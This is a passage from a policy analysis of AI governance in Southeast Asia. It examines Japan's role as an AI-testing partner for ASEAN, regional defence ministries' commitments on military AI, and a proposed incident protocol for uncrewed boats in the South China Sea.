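The strongest objection to Japan is its alliance with the United States. Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). If Japanese testers in a Malaysian data centre learned that a Chinese customer was using restricted chips, they might feel obliged to tell their own government, which might tell Washington. Malaysia would have to consider this before letting the testers in, even if it thought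 well of Japan.

China is unlikely to treat Japan as neutral either. Science and Technology Daily included Japan in its attack on the declaration's signatories. Prime Minister Takaichi expressed "serious concern" about coercion in the South China Sea at the same Manila summit where she announced Japan's AI safety partnership with ASEAN. Her remark may have pleased the Philippines, but it won't have made it easier for Japan to ask a Chinese developer about a faulty model.

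Japan also has little frontier AI of its own, so it can't offer ASEAN access to the leading models. But without a leading developer, it has less to hide and less reason to favour its own products. That advantage may shrink if Japan's state-funded model succeeds, since its makers will presumably want to sell it in Southeast Asia.

The ISEAS respondents distinguished between trusting Japan and wanting it to lead. Only 9.7% had the most confidence in Japan to maintain international rules, behind ASEAN, the United States, the EU and China. More respondents chose the EU (37.7%) than Japan (34.2%) as the best partner to hedge against the US–China rivalry. Kurlantzick adds that Japan can't match either big power's defence support, so a government that needs military protection may have to put an American or Chinese request first.

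Japan therefore looks better suited to connecting ASEAN governments with one another and with American developers than to mediating between Washington and Beijing. It could start with incident reports that omit names and with tests in local languages, where a leak would do limited damage. Singapore could share the role. More respondents (31.3%) named Singapore than any other country when asked which ASEAN member other than their own had shown the strongest leadership on regional problems. However, Singapore's government has signed the same American-led declaration as Japan's, so including it would not remove the doubts about neutrality. Indonesia or Malaysia might reassure China more, but each would need many more testers before other governments could rely on its results.

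## Military AI: what the region's defence ministries have agreed

Most civilian AI rules, including Vietnam's AI law, the EU's AI Act and ASEAN's 2024 Guide, leave out military uses. Defence ministries therefore write their own rules, usually with much more secrecy. A navy that published the error rates of its target-recognition software, as a hospital can for its diagnostic software, would help an enemy fool it. This makes it hard to arrange the independent testing that many civilian norms depend on.

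International humanitarian law limits whom armed forces may attack and requires them to take precautions to spare civilians. A general rule against harmful AI would make little sense for weapons, which are supposed to do harm. Humanitarian law applies whether or not a weapon uses AI, but its drafters assumed that a person would judge each attack.

### How AI could worsen a crisis

The worst case in the region is probably a crisis over Taiwan, in which Chinese, American and Japanese forces would operate close together. AI can turn radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted signals into a list of targets much faster than staff officers can. If commanders on each side know the other can do this, they have a reason to fire early and less time to contact the other side first.

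In its war with Iran, the US military used AI more extensively than in any earlier war, the South China Morning Post reported in May 2026. One of its systems, Palantir's Maven, analysed data from many sources and recommended possible operations. Japan's defence ministry studied the same war and concluded in September that its forces must keep up with the speed of American decision-making, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*. The government will draw on this conclusion when it revises Japan's main security documents, which it plans to do by the end of the year. Japanese officers who have to keep up with American ones will have less time to question what the software recommends.

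Accidents at sea are less dangerous but more likely. The South China Sea is crowded with fishing boats, coast guard ships and Chinese militia vessels that look like fishing boats, and recognition software could easily mistake one for another. Singapore's navy began patrolling with uncrewed boats in 2025, and the United States has supplied some to the Philippines. Nobody dies when a navy loses an uncrewed boat, so a government is under less pressure to retaliate. But commanders may also take risks with these boats that they wouldn't take with a crew aboard.

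### The ASEAN ministers' statement

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in Penang on 26 February 2025. In it they acknowledged that their armed forces were already using AI, and named an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict as risks. According to the text published by ASEAN (2025), they made four commitments:

- to promote accountable use of AI and ensure that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines"
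- to narrow the gaps between members through training, joint research and technology transfer on agreed terms
- to build shared knowledge, including through ASEAN's existing cyber defence bodies
- to encourage the working groups they run with outside partners to take up AI

The first commitment is the most useful. If a Thai naval drone rammed a fishing boat, Thailand's defence ministry could not blame the software. The ministers did not say whether the operator, the commander or the manufacturer should be held responsible. They recognised a need for safeguards on human judgement and control over the use of force, but left each country to decide what counts as control. They did not ban any weapon or agree to tell one another about accidents.

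The second and third commitments are mainly about acquiring more AI, which reflects how unequal the members are. A text from the region's defence research institutes, published by Singapore's RSIS school of international studies, lists disparities between members and cyberattacks as key challenges. A navy with no AI specialists can't tell whether a supplier's target-recognition software works, so training could make its forces safer as well as stronger.

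Little followed in 2026, although the Philippines, as chair, had named AI among its key areas for defence cooperation that year, according to The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025). When the ministers met in Cebu in October, they adopted one document for the 50th anniversary of ASEAN's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation and another for the 20th anniversary of their own meetings. Neither title mentions AI. *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (Angeles, 2026) reported that the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, set out three priorities for the wider meeting with outside partners, and that AI was not among them.

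The ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that includes the United States and China, came slightly closer to addressing military AI in July 2026. Its participants encouraged new confidence-building measures for digital security, citing AI as one reason, according to the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026). That passage concerns the security of information technology and does not cover uncrewed vessels or targeting.

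### Japan's guideline and Singapore's principles

Japan has the most detailed public procedure. Its defence minister, Gen Nakatani, announced guidelines for AI-equipped defence systems on 6 June 2025 and linked the use of AI to new ways of fighting and Japan's shrinking population (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). Each project goes through a three-stage review of risk, law and technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'*. The ministry will not permit research on lethal weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

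Suppose a company proposes a small uncrewed vehicle that carries ammunition to soldiers and a second version that shoots at enemy vehicles. The first would mostly raise questions about reliability. Reviewers of the second would have to establish who decides to fire, whether that person has enough information and time to refuse, and whether the weapon can distinguish an enemy vehicle from an ambulance.

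The reviewers are ministry officials, though, so the ministry is judging its own projects. The Japan Times raised this concern and added that the reviews will depend on how much data companies disclose about AI they regard as their intellectual property. The guidelines also cover only research and development. They contain no instructions for commanders who use finished systems, and they could exclude systems that Japan buys ready-made from the United States.

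The guidelines did not slow Japan's use of military AI. Yamaguchi (2026) traces the defence ministry's work on AI to the mid-2010s and finds that it gathered momentum after the ministry's 2024 AI strategy and 2025 guidelines. This does not necessarily count against the guidelines, because officials may approve projects more readily once they have a procedure for checking them.

Singapore's defence ministry announced in 2021 that military AI should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. Under these four principles, a system should have a defined use and people who answer for its results. Developers should test it to a level that suits that use and protect it against attacks designed to mislead it. It should also be safe for the people and equipment around it. The principles are brief, and the ministry has not published a review procedure as detailed as Japan's. Few other defence ministries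 in ASEAN have published anything comparable.

### Endorsements and votes

The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits on responsible military AI in 2023. The same year, the United States launched a political declaration under which governments would review the legality of AI weapons, train their operators and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both are voluntary, and the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI more broadly don't bind governments either.

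| Text or vote | Japan | Singapore | Other ASEAN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Decided individually; no joint ASEAN position |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed, and co-hosted the summit | Decided individually; no joint ASEAN position |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | None among the endorsers in November 2023 |
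| UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, December 2023 (152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions) | For | For | None against or abstaining |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 (159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions) | For | For | None against or abstaining |

ASEAN governments evidently find it easier to support a UN resolution than a US-drafted text. A UN vote aligns them with most of the world and gives the United States and China little to object to. Japan and Singapore, which have close defence ties with the United States, supported both.

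China and the United States have been moving away from these texts. China endorsed the 2023 Call to Action but not the 2024 Blueprint. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons but against its 2025 successor. At the third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

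### When two uncrewed boats collide

Confidence-building measures help rival forces avoid mistaking an accident or an exercise for an attack. The most common are notification (telling the other side in advance what forces will do), hotlines that officials have agreed to answer, and incident rules, which set out what opposing crews do when they meet. Governments can adopt these measures without settling their disputes or being on good terms.

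An incident in December 2016 shows why uncrewed craft need attention. A Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The American ship operating the drone was nearby and asked for it back by radio, so people on both sides could see what was happening. China returned the drone five days later.

Suppose an uncrewed Philippine patrol boat and an uncrewed Chinese one collide at night near Scarborough Shoal, which both countries claim. The video feeds stop. The operators in Manila and in southern China can't tell whether the other boat rammed theirs, suffered a software fault or lost its signal. Each side sends an armed, crewed ship to recover the wreckage before the other can study it, and by dawn the two ships are competing for the debris.

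A modest agreement could interrupt this sequence in several places:

1. Before any patrol, each navy tells the other the broad area in which it operates uncrewed boats and gives a telephone number for the duty officer.
2. Within an hour of a collision, the duty officers exchange the time and position and say whether a person was steering. Neither has to admit fault.
3. Crewed ships stay at an agreed distance while the two sides arrange who collects which wreck.
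4. Both navies preserve their logs and exchange the boats' tracks and steering commands, but not their sensor data.

Notification is the hardest part to get governments to accept, because it reveals something about patrols and because announcing a patrol to a rival claimant could look like asking for permission. A large notification area would deal with the first problem, and a clause stating that notices have no effect on territorial claims would help with the second. China may also see little reason to help the Philippines patrol waters that Beijing considers its own, although it too could lose expensive boats.

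No existing arrangement covers the whole case.

| Arrangement | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| International collision regulations (1972) | Rules on steering, lights and keeping a lookout | No crisis contact; written with human lookouts in mind |
| Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea (2002) | A promise of self-restraint and voluntary notice of joint exercises | No rules for uncrewed craft |
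| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (2014) | Radio signals and safe distances for naval ships | Voluntary; assumes crews; omits coast guards |
| ASEAN–China hotline for maritime emergencies (2016) | A line between foreign ministries | No technical procedure for the navies |

Officials could use the hotline for the first call, and the 2014 code could help the crewed ships that arrive later, provided both ships belong to navies. But it is unclear whether the uncrewed boats have a warship's immunity from seizure, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a crew.

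ASEAN and China are also negotiating a code of conduct for the South China Sea, which could include a rule on drones. President Marcos said in November that the code was 85–90% complete (Oliquino, *ASEAN-China code of conduct nears completion on last day of summit*, 2026). Until it is finished, both sides remain committed to the 2002 declaration (Reuters, *ASEAN, China committed to follow South China Sea declaration*, 2026). Adding a chapter on drones now could delay the code further, so a separate technical annex that negotiators could adopt later would be safer.

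Coast guard crews could meanwhile practise for encounters with uncrewed vessels. The Lowy Institute's *DIPLOMEX* describes a proposed diplomatic exercise that would teach crews what to say to defuse a stand-off. Its organisers could include an incident in which there is nobody on board the other vessel to talk to.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Thorbecke reported that China's account of the talks referred to keeping AI "always under human control". No written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control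 of military SI* (2026).

Without a text, even the agreement's scope is unclear. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes it as covering "major" decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The word "major" matters because many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, since a sailor would react too slowly. A rule that humans must "always" be involved might forbid that mode, while a rule about major decisions would not. Neither rule would settle whether an officer who approves a hundred recommended targets in an hour is involved in any useful sense.

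Joe Biden and Xi had made an earlier, narrower but firmer promise in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in a written statement, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Neither promise came with a way to check compliance.

ASEAN could propose that the United States and China put a sentence on human control over the use of force in writing at their next meeting. Its own ministers referred to the principle in 2025. A long list of rules would probably fail, since Trump rejected global AI regulation during the same week's diplomacy (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But a sentence on human control would not prevent the collision near Scarborough Shoal, because a navigation error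 doesn't involve a decision to use force.

### Whether ASEAN's forums are strong enough

The obvious venue for a regional agreement on military AI is the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting-Plus (ADMM-Plus), which brings ASEAN's eleven members together with Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Critics of ASEAN's forums have plenty of evidence that the ADMM-Plus is too weak. It works by consensus, and China sent only its defence attaché in Manila to the October 2026 meeting, its lowest-ranking representative ever, according to Chinese state media cited by Angeles. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *ADMM‑Plus convenes with China topics being exploited* (2026) called the meeting an exercise in bloc-building.

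But both powers already belong to the forum, and a new body would have to persuade them to join. Singapore makes much the same case. Its defence ministry values the forum for its openness and as a platform for practical cooperation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026). In their *Joint Statement by the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting Plus* (2025), the forum's ministers promised to continue confidence-building measures. The forum also has a working group on maritime security, in which naval officers could draft a procedure for uncrewed boats. The Philippines and Japan chair that group, which is awkward because China has maritime disputes with both.

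ADMM-Plus is unlikely to restrain anyone in a war over Taiwan, which is not a member and which Beijing treats as an internal matter. But a list of duty officers' telephone numbers is a much smaller request, and China can agree to it without conceding anything about sovereignty. The 2014 code is a mildly encouraging precedent. Navies discussed it for more than a decade at the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a meeting outside ASEAN that also includes China and the United States, before adopting it in the Chinese port of Qingdao.

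Singapore chairs the defence meetings in 2027 and will also have to handle an American proposal for a US–ASEAN defence framework. In *Singapore to steer 'mutually beneficial' US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities*, Cepeda (2026) reports that analysts expect the framework to focus on maritime security, training and capacity-building. It could fund identification beacons on Philippine drones or teach operators how to report a lost one. It can't provide a hotline to Beijing, because China would not be a party to it. Thailand has already warned that the framework should not deepen divisions, and if Beijing sees it as a military bloc, Singapore may find it harder to win Chinese support for a drone protocol in the wider forum.
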